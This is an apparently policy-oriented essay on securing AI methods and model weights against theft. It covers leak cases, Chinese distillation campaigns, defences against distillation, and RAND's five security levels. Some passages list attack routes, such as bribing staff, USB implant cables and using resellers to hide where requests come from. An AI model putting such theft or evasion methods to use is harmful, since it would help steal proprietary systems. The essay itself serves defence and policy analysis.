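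### What stolen methods are worth without the chips

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers two simple models of how methods and compute combine. Let C be an index of capability, A the quality of a lab's methods and T its training compute. If methods help equally at every scale, then

C = A × T

In the extreme case where methods help only as far as compute allows,

C = min(A, T) × T

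Suppose that A and T are both 100 for the leader and 10 for the rival. In the first model, the rival starts with a capability of 100, and stealing the leader's methods raises this to 1,000. In the second, the theft changes nothing at first, because the smaller of A and T is still 10. But if the rival later gets enough chips to raise T to 50, the stolen methods give it a capability of 2,500 (50 × 50), compared with 500 (10 × 50) using its own. A government that relaxes chip controls after such a theft therefore also lets its rival use the stolen methods.

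A stolen compute-independent method would help a rival immediately, however few chips it had. It could also help groups much smaller than a state. But these methods are also the easiest for a rival to find on its own, because small experiments are enough to show that they work.

A compute-dependent method is useful only to a thief who has chips, but stealing it may save more research than stealing a method that works at any scale. Someone who stole the Chinchilla finding before its publication would have avoided a year of experiments on eight H100s. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* makes the related point that a method which needs scale may look modest or even harmful in a small test. A rival might therefore try such a method and drop it, unless it learned that a leading lab had tested the method at full size and kept it.

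The need for scale gives less protection against rivals with more chips, so it is a much better safeguard against criminal groups and small states than against China. A company with 10,000 H200s could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in three months, more than 2,000 times the budget at which the MIT researchers estimated a 352-fold gain from the transformer. The largest Chinese companies therefore have enough hardware to benefit from every compute-dependent method in the table above. Some unpublished methods may pay off only in much larger runs, but outsiders cannot tell.

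New methods may not always favour large clusters. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that past methods may have favoured them because labs were expanding their compute and wanted methods that could use it. Companies that expect to stay short of chips have reason to look for methods that work with fewer, and some of what they find may be of little interest to American labs.

Foley and colleagues conclude that hardware controls can slow the most important advances but cannot stop progress. They raise the possibility of monitoring or shaping algorithmic research but consider it politically and practically difficult, and they make no proposals about secrecy or incentives for security. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, calls for developers to secure their algorithmic secrets, possibly with government help, and suggests that this has received less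 attention than securing weights. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with small budgets catch up with the frontier, acknowledges that they could catch up much more slowly if leading companies kept their innovations secret.

Forethought doubts that anyone can keep compute-dependent methods secret for long while training runs keep growing. The larger the run, the more such a method improves on its predecessor, and the less skill a researcher needs to notice it. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, Forethought argues, even a bad implementation might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, compared with 1,000 for a good one, so someone would soon find it. By the same reasoning, such American secrets will last longer if China's largest training runs stay small, so secrecy depends partly on the chip controls it is supposed to supplement.

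## Which secrets would help a rival most?

A company with thousands of chips and experienced researchers would usually gain most from stolen methods, because it could use them in every model it trained afterwards. A criminal group or small state with a few servers would gain more from stolen weights, which work without further training. A model that can do AI research by itself may be an exception, because a large company could use its weights to develop new methods.

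### A finished model or the means to build one

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, compares the two kinds of theft. It defines algorithmic insights as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. The definition includes working code as well as ideas, but excludes weights, raw data and anything already public.

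Stolen weights are useful immediately, but they go out of date. When DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, the company estimated that it trailed the best models by three to six months (Gordon 2026, *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*). If so, a leading model stolen on its release date would help DeepSeek for about that long, until its own models caught up. A model stolen before release would help for longer. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that the theft of these unreleased models would most harm American interests.

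Using a stolen method takes chips, data and skilled staff, but a thief without them could sell it to someone who has them. Unlike stolen weights, a stolen method can improve one model after another.

RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and training then rewards the first model for answers that score well. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine an adversary obtaining this technique before its publication. The adversary could have made any large language model it trained more useful and better behaved, although it would not have gained a new model. The advantage would have compounded with each generation of models.

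The value of such a theft would have depended heavily on its timing. The first public description that RAND cites dates from 2017, when researchers were using the technique on Atari games and simulated robots, and there were no large language models to improve. A thief would have had to wait years for a good use of it. A theft in 2021, while OpenAI was adapting the technique to GPT-3, would have been worth far more. But OpenAI described that work publicly in early 2022, after which the thief's only advantage would have been a head start.

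A thief who steals a model's weights also learns some of the methods used to build it. AMD (2026) read the labels on 497,220 blocks of numbers in Kimi K3's public weights file to plan how to spread the model over several chips. Labels like these show how many layers a network has and how many sub-networks each layer contains. A thief could learn much of a closed model's architecture in the same way, but the weights would not show the learning rate, the mixture of training text or the ideas that failed.

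### What it takes to run stolen weights

To run a stolen model, a thief needs enough chips to hold it in memory. A model with a trillion one-byte weights fills 1,000 gigabytes. *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from the supercomputing centre Discoverer, describes a standard server of eight H200 chips with 141 gigabytes each, or 1,128 gigabytes in total. The model barely fits, leaving little memory for the text of users' conversations. *Kimi-K2-Instruct*, a guide from vLLM, a popular program for running models, lists 16 H200s as a tested set-up for an earlier Kimi model of this size.

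Engineers can shrink the file by storing each weight less precisely. At half a byte per weight, Kimi K2.6 takes 594 gigabytes and fits comfortably on one server. Kimi K3 uses about half a byte for most of its 2.78 trillion weights and still fills 1.56 terabytes. Each word passes through only 16 of the 896 sub-networks in a layer, which saves arithmetic but not memory. AMD explains that all of them must stay in memory because different words need different ones. Kimi K3 fits on eight of AMD's newest chips, while NVIDIA's guide, *Kimi-K3*, uses 32 H200s.

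Serving many users takes far more hardware than running one copy. NVIDIA tested Kimi K3 on long agent tasks, in which the model typically read 64,000 word fragments and wrote 400. 32 H200s handled about four sessions at once, while 16 of the newer GB300 chips handled 24, though the GB300 tests used some software speed-ups that the H200 test did not. At the H200 rate, a company with 10,000 H200s could run about 1,250 such sessions at once. Short chats need much less hardware. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes how to reduce the hardware needed per user by spreading a single model over 128 H200s that process many requests together, but this helps only an operator with that many chips and plenty of users.

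Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces DeepSeek's own figures for one day in February 2025, when the company served its V3 and R1 models to millions of users. DeepSeek used about 1,800 H800 chips on average and 2,200 at the peak.

Even a company that owns a model's weights can lack enough chips to serve it widely. ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut* reports that DeepSeek limited the availability of V4-Pro at launch because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity". The South China Morning Post reports that the company expected the shortage to last until Huawei shipped its new processors in quantity later in the year. A thief with the same hardware would have had the same problem. But DeepSeek made a 75 per cent price cut permanent the following month, so the shortage may have eased quickly. Weaker chips can also run the model. LMSYS's *Pushing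 the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes running it on H20s, which lack the newest chips' built-in support for very compact number formats.

Chip controls therefore do little to stop an intelligence agency from running a few copies of a stolen model to look for software flaws. They do much more to stop a company from selling the model to the public or a government from running it throughout its armed forces. The Cipher Brief points out that a rival could get around this limit by using the stolen model to train a smaller one that needs fewer chips. The smaller model would probably be somewhat less capable.

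### What each kind of method saves

A better architecture can save the most compute. The transformer and the mixture of experts had the largest estimated gains in the University of Chicago study. But how well an architecture performs depends on the hardware. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains that DeepSeek designed V3 around the 2,048 H800s that trained it, to get round the chips' limits on memory and on communication with each other. An American architecture designed for the newest chips might run poorly on older ones, in which case a Chinese lab would have to adapt it.

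Training algorithms can prevent failed runs as well as reduce computation. RAND's examples include "gradient clipping", which caps the size of each correction to the model so that one bad batch of text does not ruin it. Other techniques save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them when needed, or by dividing the training software's records among many chips instead of storing a full copy on each. These techniques let a rival train a larger model on the chips it has. RAND's examples are all public, so only a lab's unpublished improvements on them would be worth stealing.

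Finding good hyperparameters takes a lot of compute because the direct way to choose one, such as the learning rate, is to train the same model many times with different values and compare the results. In *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 120 versions of a model with a billion weights, each on 100 billion word fragments. They varied the learning rate and the batch size, which is how much text the model processes before each update to its weights. The same search for a model with 100 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion fragments, would take 120 × 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 7 × 10²⁶, which is seven times the level that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below.

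Labs therefore search with small models and extrapolate. *Power Lines* (2025), which derives rules of this kind from hundreds of models, notes that the largest training runs leave no room for tuning. Li and colleagues trained 3,700 models in all, using nearly a million hours on H800 chips, more than a third of what DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run. The result was two short formulas:

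η = 1.79 × N⁻⁰·⁷¹³ × D⁰·³⁰⁷

B = 0.58 × D⁰·⁵⁷¹

Here η is the best learning rate, B is the best batch size in word fragments, N is the number of weights and D is the number of fragments in the training text. For the billion-weight model, the formulas give a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch size of 1.1 million fragments. Anyone could memorise the formulas or photograph them on a screen. At a 2025 Council on Foreign Relations event, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code".

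The formulas by Li and colleagues are probably worth much less than that. On the billion-weight model, their settings gave a loss within 0.09 per cent of the lowest found in the search, compared with 0.4 to 1 per cent for older published formulas. The constants in the Chinchilla work imply that a gap of 0.9 per cent in a model of this size is equivalent to very roughly a fifth more compute. Small errors in the settings also matter little, because the loss barely changes near the best ones.

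A stolen formula may not suit the thief's own training run either. Li and colleagues report that theirs holds for different architectures and mixtures of text. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on another model, found that such formulas depend strongly on the text used to measure the loss. Its learning rate was about 60 per cent higher than another lab's formula gave, even after a rough correction for the labs' different ways of lowering the rate during training. A thief would avoid most of the search but would still need to run some tests. Scaling laws, such as the Chinchilla rule for dividing a compute budget, save a rival the same sort of experiments and are just as short.

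A data recipe specifies which sources to use, what to filter out, how much of each kind of text to include and how to generate artificial examples. A rival with the recipe could skip test runs, because the surest way to judge a mixture is to train a model on it. The recipe doesn't include the data, though, and a rival with different sources would have to adjust the proportions.

Post-training methods, which improve a model after it has learned to predict text, could help rivals with very few chips. One public method, low-rank adaptation, trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the originals unchanged. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that small teams or even individuals could use cheap methods like this to strengthen a public model. With a good secret method and a copy of Kimi K3, a group could skip the expensive initial training. But Forethought suspects that reinforcement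 learning works badly below a certain scale, so the leading labs' best methods may be less useful to small groups.

Inference techniques reduce the number of chips needed to run a finished model, or get better answers from it. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several words and the large model checks them together, which is faster than having the large model write them one at a time. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) recorded a hundredfold increase in DeepSeek V4's speed over 26 days. Much of this probably came from fixing slow early software, but it shows how poorly an unfamiliar model can run at first. Engineers around the world share such fixes for a public model, but a thief with a closed model would have to do this work alone, unless they also stole the lab's serving software.

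Records of failed experiments can save a rival from repeating them. After analysing their discussions with experts, RAND's researchers listed "knowing what does not work" as one feature of an insight. If a lab tests twenty ideas at 10²² FLOP each and keeps two, a list of the other eighteen could save a rival about 125,000 hours on an H200-class chip. Labs rarely publish such lists, and nobody can work them out from the finished model. But a list can also mislead a rival, because an idea that failed in a small model may work in a large one, or with different data.

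### Value and ease of defence

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe six properties of an insight but do not score particular secrets. Complexity, access, medium and observability affect how easily an insight leaks, while transferability and shelf life affect how much a rival would want it. The table below uses rough judgements to rate a learning-rate formula and a complete training system on these properties. A complete training system is all the software that turns raw text into a finished model on thousands of chips.

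| Property | What it asks | Learning-rate formula | Complete training system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | How much must a thief carry away? | One line | Tens of thousands of lines of code |
| Access | Who needs it to do their job? | A few researchers; others need only the number for their run | Many engineers, though few need all of it |
| Medium | Where is it kept? | Notes, chat messages and memory | Code repositories, manuals and engineers' experience |
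| Observability | Can outsiders detect it? | Hardly at all | Only partly, from the lab's results and prices |
| Transferability | Does it work elsewhere? | Fairly well, after some tests | Poorly on different chips |
| Shelf life | How long does it stay useful? | Until the lab changes its methods or a rival does its own search | Years for the whole, less for some parts |

The formula is harder to protect than the training system because one person can memorize it. A thief would need much longer to copy and understand the training system, which gives security staff more chances to notice the theft. The system is also more valuable, since rebuilding it might take a large team years.

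Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that an insight's strategic value does not correlate strongly with how easy it is to defend. This is their judgement after consulting about twenty experts, most of them in security, and not a statistical finding. The transformer, for example, was enormously valuable, but someone could have given it away in a casual conversation. A lab therefore can't assume that locking up its largest and most obvious assets will protect the important ones.

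RAND declines to say which insights should be secret. Its researchers argue that the answer depends on how much harm an insight could enable, how soon others would discover it, and whether its spread would do more good than harm. They leave those questions to companies and policymakers. Their insight security levels describe only what it would take to protect a chosen secret from a given adversary. The researchers also decline to match protections to kinds of insight, because a single method may exist in code, in a document and in several people's memories, each vulnerable to a different kind of theft.

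### Do methods matter more than a larger cluster?

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted in June 2024 that within a few years new methods would matter more than a computing cluster 10 or 100 times larger. Aschenbrenner reasoned that if methods improve about threefold a year and American labs are years ahead, their secrets will be worth 10 or 100 times more compute. Aschenbrenner also thought labs would soon run out of text to train on. After that, more chips would not help without a new approach, so China could not progress if it were denied that approach.

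If methods improve threefold to sixfold a year, a tenfold advantage requires a lead of 1.3 to 2.1 years, and a hundredfold advantage requires twice that. DeepSeek estimated that it lagged by three to six months. Even if better methods explained the whole gap, they would be equivalent to having only 1.3 to 2.4 times as much compute. By this measure, the prediction was far too high for 2026.

But the prediction assumed that American labs would keep their secrets, and they may not have. In April 2026 a White House adviser accused Chinese developers of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American technology, and OpenAI and Anthropic have accused DeepSeek of training on their models' outputs. According to Gordon, China's foreign ministry called the adviser's claims groundless. If the accusations are true, better security would have made the lead longer, though nobody knows by how much. DeepSeek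 also compared V4 with models that American companies had released, not with the stronger ones they may have kept private.

Aschenbrenner was right that labs needed a new approach, but the one they found spread quickly. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and learn from their own successful attempts. DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, four months later. In the CFR conversation, Amodei said that reasoning models had reduced the need for new data and that other companies had developed them after OpenAI did. RAND cites the idea of reasoning models as an example of an insight that outsiders can easily notice and copy. Better security might have hidden the details, but OpenAI could not sell the product without revealing that the approach worked.

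Amodei also argued that a lab with more chips can still build a better model however good the methods become, so chips would matter even if a lab had a large lead in methods.

Aschenbrenner also claimed that methods would need the highest level of protection years before weights did. This was reasonable in 2024. Anyone can now download a better model than GPT-4, so stolen GPT-4 weights would have lost most of their value within two years, while a good training method from the same period could still be useful. But a lab cannot fully protect its architecture while leaving its weights exposed, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat adequate protection of weights as a precondition for protecting methods. They add that a company might reasonably protect its weights much more strongly than its methods if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights, the reverse of Aschenbrenner's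 order. By 2026 losing weights had also become more dangerous, because the best closed models could break into browser software in ways that Kimi K3 could not.

Aschenbrenner worried most about the theft of a model able to automate AI research, which even a rival far behind could use to discover its own methods. Chips would still limit how many copies the rival could run, and a chip running a copy couldn't be used for the experiments those copies proposed. If such a model were as demanding as Kimi K3 on NVIDIA's long tasks, 10,000 H200s would support about 1,250 AI researchers and leave no chips for their experiments.

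## How have weights, methods and capabilities leaked so far?

The best-documented leaks from American AI companies involve engineering files and models' answers, not weights. A jury has examined one major case in detail, but the evidence for most of the others comes from company lawsuits, government accusations or press reports.

### Employees

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage (stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government). Ding copied more than 2,000 pages from Google's network to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's press release *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Prosecutors had earlier alleged a larger theft, which The Wire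 China puts at 105 trade secrets and more than 14,000 pages.

The files described how Google builds the supercomputers that train its models, including its own AI chips, the network cards that link them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. Such files could help a country short of Nvidia chips design its own, although it would still need a factory able to make them. While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China and told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

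In August the trial judge threw out the espionage convictions, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stood. Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

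In October, the State Department went further than the court and imposed sanctions on Ding's company, Zhisuan, on MiraclePlus, a Beijing investor in start-ups, and on three partnerships linked to MiraclePlus. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that the department accuses them of taking part in the theft or supporting it, but this is an official allegation, not a verdict. The court record establishes theft by an employee with business plans in China, but not an operation by the Chinese state. The theft convictions did not depend on whether anyone had built anything from the files.

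The judge described the former Google engineer's theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Yet the engineer copied files for about eleven months and was indicted nearly two years after the first upload. This raises doubts about Google's security at the time, since a trained agent would probably have been harder to catch.

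AI companies also accuse one another's recruits of theft. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li for claims including misappropriation of trade secrets, fraud and breach of a confidentiality agreement (*Complaint*, 2025). Li allegedly uploaded xAI's entire source code to a personal cloud account before accepting a job at OpenAI, which later withdrew the offer. xAI also alleges that Li confessed in meetings and in a handwritten note but had changed the password to an important account, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*. Li's lawyer accepted that the judge would issue a temporary restraining order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). Such an order limits what a defendant may do while the case continues but does not decide whether the accusations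 are true.

xAI had less success against OpenAI itself. Eight engineers and executives left xAI in the summer of 2025, and nearly all of them went to OpenAI. xAI sued, alleging a scheme to obtain its secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026, writing, in words quoted by Courthouse News, that "mere possession of trade secrets" does not amount to misappropriation. Lin dismissed a revised version for good in June. xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything, or that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have done so, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026).

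Lin also held that asking a new employee to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Engineers can therefore carry a good deal of know-how between labs without giving the old employer a case against the new one. Once several labs know a method, a foreign intelligence service can steal it from whichever has the weakest security.

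Even a company that can prove someone took its code may be unable to prove that a rival used it. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an article by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, explains that a finished model does not show which code contributed to which ability. Finding out may require access to the rival's internal systems, training data and development history.

### Break-ins and escaped weights

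In July 2024, The New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker copied details of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. Executives told the staff and the board but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

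This account comes from the newspaper's unnamed sources, and no court has tested it. If it is right, the hacker could still have taken something valuable without accessing the weights, such as working settings or records of failed experiments.

Weights have leaked after developers shared them with outsiders. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA language model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on the internet forum 4chan. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online without permission. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an old model. Neither model was the strongest of its day, and neither leak required a break-in at the developer, because anyone who had been given a copy could leak it.

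Other thefts may have stayed secret. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. A company that does notice may say nothing, to avoid alarming customers and investors. The public learned of the OpenAI break-in more than a year after it happened, and might never have learned of it if nobody had talked to a reporter.

The known cases are a poor sample because careless thieves are much more likely to end up in court than careful ones. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official, told The Wire China that Ding "went on a marketing spree" in China with the technology he had allegedly stolen. An intelligence service would not advertise its thefts that way. Nobody can therefore estimate the total amount of theft by counting prosecutions. A strong Chinese model does not prove that a method was stolen either, since its developer might have discovered the method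 independently or learned from an American model's answers.

### Learning from a model's answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small example in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They then trained Alibaba's existing Qwen2.5-72B model on these examples.

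That case comes from AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. The review also found that Alibaba researchers had used GPT-4 to generate training data in languages other than Chinese. A team that included researchers from the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to teach a smaller model how to coordinate AI agents on programming problems. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports on an earlier review of more than 80 papers and patents, which found that military researchers had trained systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

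These documents are good evidence that distillation is common, because the people doing it wrote them. They don't necessarily show wrongdoing, since AI companies everywhere distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling another company's model in breach of its terms. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models.

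The most detailed official accusation came on 8 September 2026, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of word fragments from American models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly used resellers that hide where requests come from, because American developers restrict access from China. Their main targets included reasoning, programming and the skills models need to work as agents.

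The agencies give company names, lists of models and approximate dates. They conclude from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of how these companies develop AI. But the amount of data a company collected does not show how much its models gained. Measuring that would require an estimate of how well the models would perform without the answers from American models. The agencies also write that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that this is an inference, with no direct evidence of state direction.

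Some details are also odd. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September, while the original V3 and R1 came out in December 2024 and January 2025. The agencies may mean the updated versions that DeepSeek released later in 2025, but then these two models could not have been used to train the originals, which first alarmed Washington. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model. None of this refutes the main accusation, which may draw on classified evidence or American companies' records, but it is a reason not to treat every entry as established.

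### How much of China's progress does it explain?

AsiaOne reports that a US official said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, mostly sides with the second view, despite calling for sanctions on labs that use fraud to get access. Fedasiuk attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and describes Moonshot's work on large groups of cooperating agents as the company's own. In this view, ending the campaigns would slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

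The quantities and dates also suggest that distillation played a limited role. Ten billion word fragments would be a thousandth of a training text of 10 trillion, so the Chinese models must have learned most of their general knowledge elsewhere. Distilled answers matter more in the later stages of training, when a few thousand good examples can teach a model how to approach a kind of problem. The agencies allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot released K3 in July, so unless Moonshot had earlier access, Fable's answers could have affected only the last weeks of K3's training, though they may still have improved it a good deal.

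The agencies also call DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. Anthropic's list price for Claude Sonnet 4's output is $15 per million tokens, so ten billion tokens would cost $150,000, less than 3 per cent of the reported figure. DeepSeek would have saved the cost of the American research behind the answers, which is far higher than the price of the answers.

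Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique. When American officials raised the matter at a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, the Chinese officials said they were open to acting on cases of intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments, according to the US official. PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns* reports that the Chinese embassy had called a similar White House accusation in April "pure slander". CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* adds that the American companies face lawsuits from authors, artists and publishers who say the companies trained on their work illegally. These lawsuits weaken the companies' moral position but do not rebut the allegation that Chinese developers disguised who they were.

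Distillation also has drawbacks for developers who rely on it. The Shanghai researchers warned that too much of it could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios doubted that the abilities of distilled models would hold up as American companies got better at detecting and limiting the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

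### Why chip limits and locked files do not stop it

In distillation, the American company's chips do the expensive computation needed to produce each answer. The Chinese developer pays for an answer once and can then train on it repeatedly. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this reuse of costly queries attracts developers short of computing power.

The Shanghai experiment shows how little hardware distillation can take. If each of the 10,750 examples had 2,000 word fragments, one pass through them would take about 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP (6 × 72 billion weights × 21.5 million fragments). Eight H200-class chips could do that in less than an hour. Alibaba reported training the original model on up to 18 trillion fragments, which would take more than 800,000 times as much computation by the same formula. A limit on chips can therefore restrict the original training but hardly affects distillation.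 However, distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and a developer still needs a strong trained model to start from, either its own or an open-weight one.

Protecting the weights file does not prevent distillation either, because a company could keep its weights perfectly secure and still send millions of useful answers to a rival. The rival learns selected skills but does not get the weights or the methods that produced them, so the company loses less than it would if the file were stolen. But the company can't keep its answers secret from its customers, because answers are what it sells.

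### Defences against distillation

The three agencies recommend that AI companies look for accounts that behave unlike ordinary customers, such as new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and subscriptions that produce far more traffic than one person could. They also want AI companies, cloud providers and resellers to compare records, because a campaign spread over several services may look harmless to each of them. SecureWorld notes that the agencies do not say who would organise this sharing among competitors or what legal protection the companies would have.

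Detection will produce false alarms. Suppose one heavy user in a thousand is running a distillation campaign, and a detector catches 90 per cent of campaigns but also flags 1 per cent of honest heavy users. It would flag about eleven honest customers for every campaign it caught. These figures are hypothetical, but false alarms are a serious problem whenever campaigns are rare, and blocking every flagged account would drive away a company's best customers.

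The agencies therefore suggest changing the answers that suspected accounts receive. A company might give them shallower reasoning, so that the answers remain useful to read but are less useful for training a rival's model. The agencies advise against telling the account holder, who could otherwise switch to another account. They would make an exception for safety researchers and outside testers. An honest company flagged by mistake would unknowingly pay for worse answers.

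Companies can also show only a model's conclusions and hide its step-by-step reasoning, which is especially valuable for training because it teaches another model how to reach an answer. Hiding the reasoning makes answers harder for legitimate users to check, and the agencies allege that DeepSeek found ways to extract it anyway. Watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in a model's outputs, may help identify other models trained on those outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government was finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones. Published watermark tests would be better evidence of such training than the volume of traffic.

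None of these measures can stop distillation completely. Fedasiuk considers a ban unenforceable because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. A developer can also buy conversations that other people have had with the model. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this route as much harder to close than direct campaigns. Distillers can also adapt quickly. According to SecureWorld, the agencies report that MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. A company can keep its best model for internal use so that rivals can't collect its answers, but it then gives up the revenue from selling access.

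## How can model weights be protected?

Anthropic expects model weights to become harder to protect, according to a security blog's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). One reason is that as AI companies make distillation harder, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison. Anthropic also expects to use more data centres, run by providers with uneven security, and thinks AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defences are maturing.

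Defenders have two advantages. The weights of a frontier model fill a very large file, so copying them takes time and someone may notice. Few people need to copy them, because researchers can use a model without reading its weights.

### RAND's five security levels

Most discussions of weight security use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists, and listed 38 attack methods that could help someone steal weights. Some are familiar, such as cracking a password or tricking an employee into revealing one. Others include bribing staff, tampering with a supplier's equipment, picking up the faint radio signals that computers give off, and armed break-ins. RAND found real examples of most of the 38 methods. Some of the tools are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give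 an attacker full remote control of a computer.

RAND then defined five classes of attacker by the people, time and money available for one operation. Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, describes the protection needed against one class and includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one operation | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, basic encryption |
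| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, tracking of copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Central storage, narrow interfaces, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Encryption during use, hardware limits on outgoing data, checks on investors |
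| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, formal verification of key hardware |

Stealing a model can be much cheaper than training one. RAND cites an estimate that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train, so a $10 million operation that stole it would have cost about an eighth as much. A state may spend even less on one theft, because it can reuse tools and access it has already paid for.

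SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. If an attacker had a one-in-ten chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through two would be one in 100, and the chance of getting through eight would be one in 100 million. Real layers are rarely that independent, since one corrupt administrator or one flaw in shared software may let an attacker through several at once. The layers also don't protect a copy of the weights left on a less secure server.

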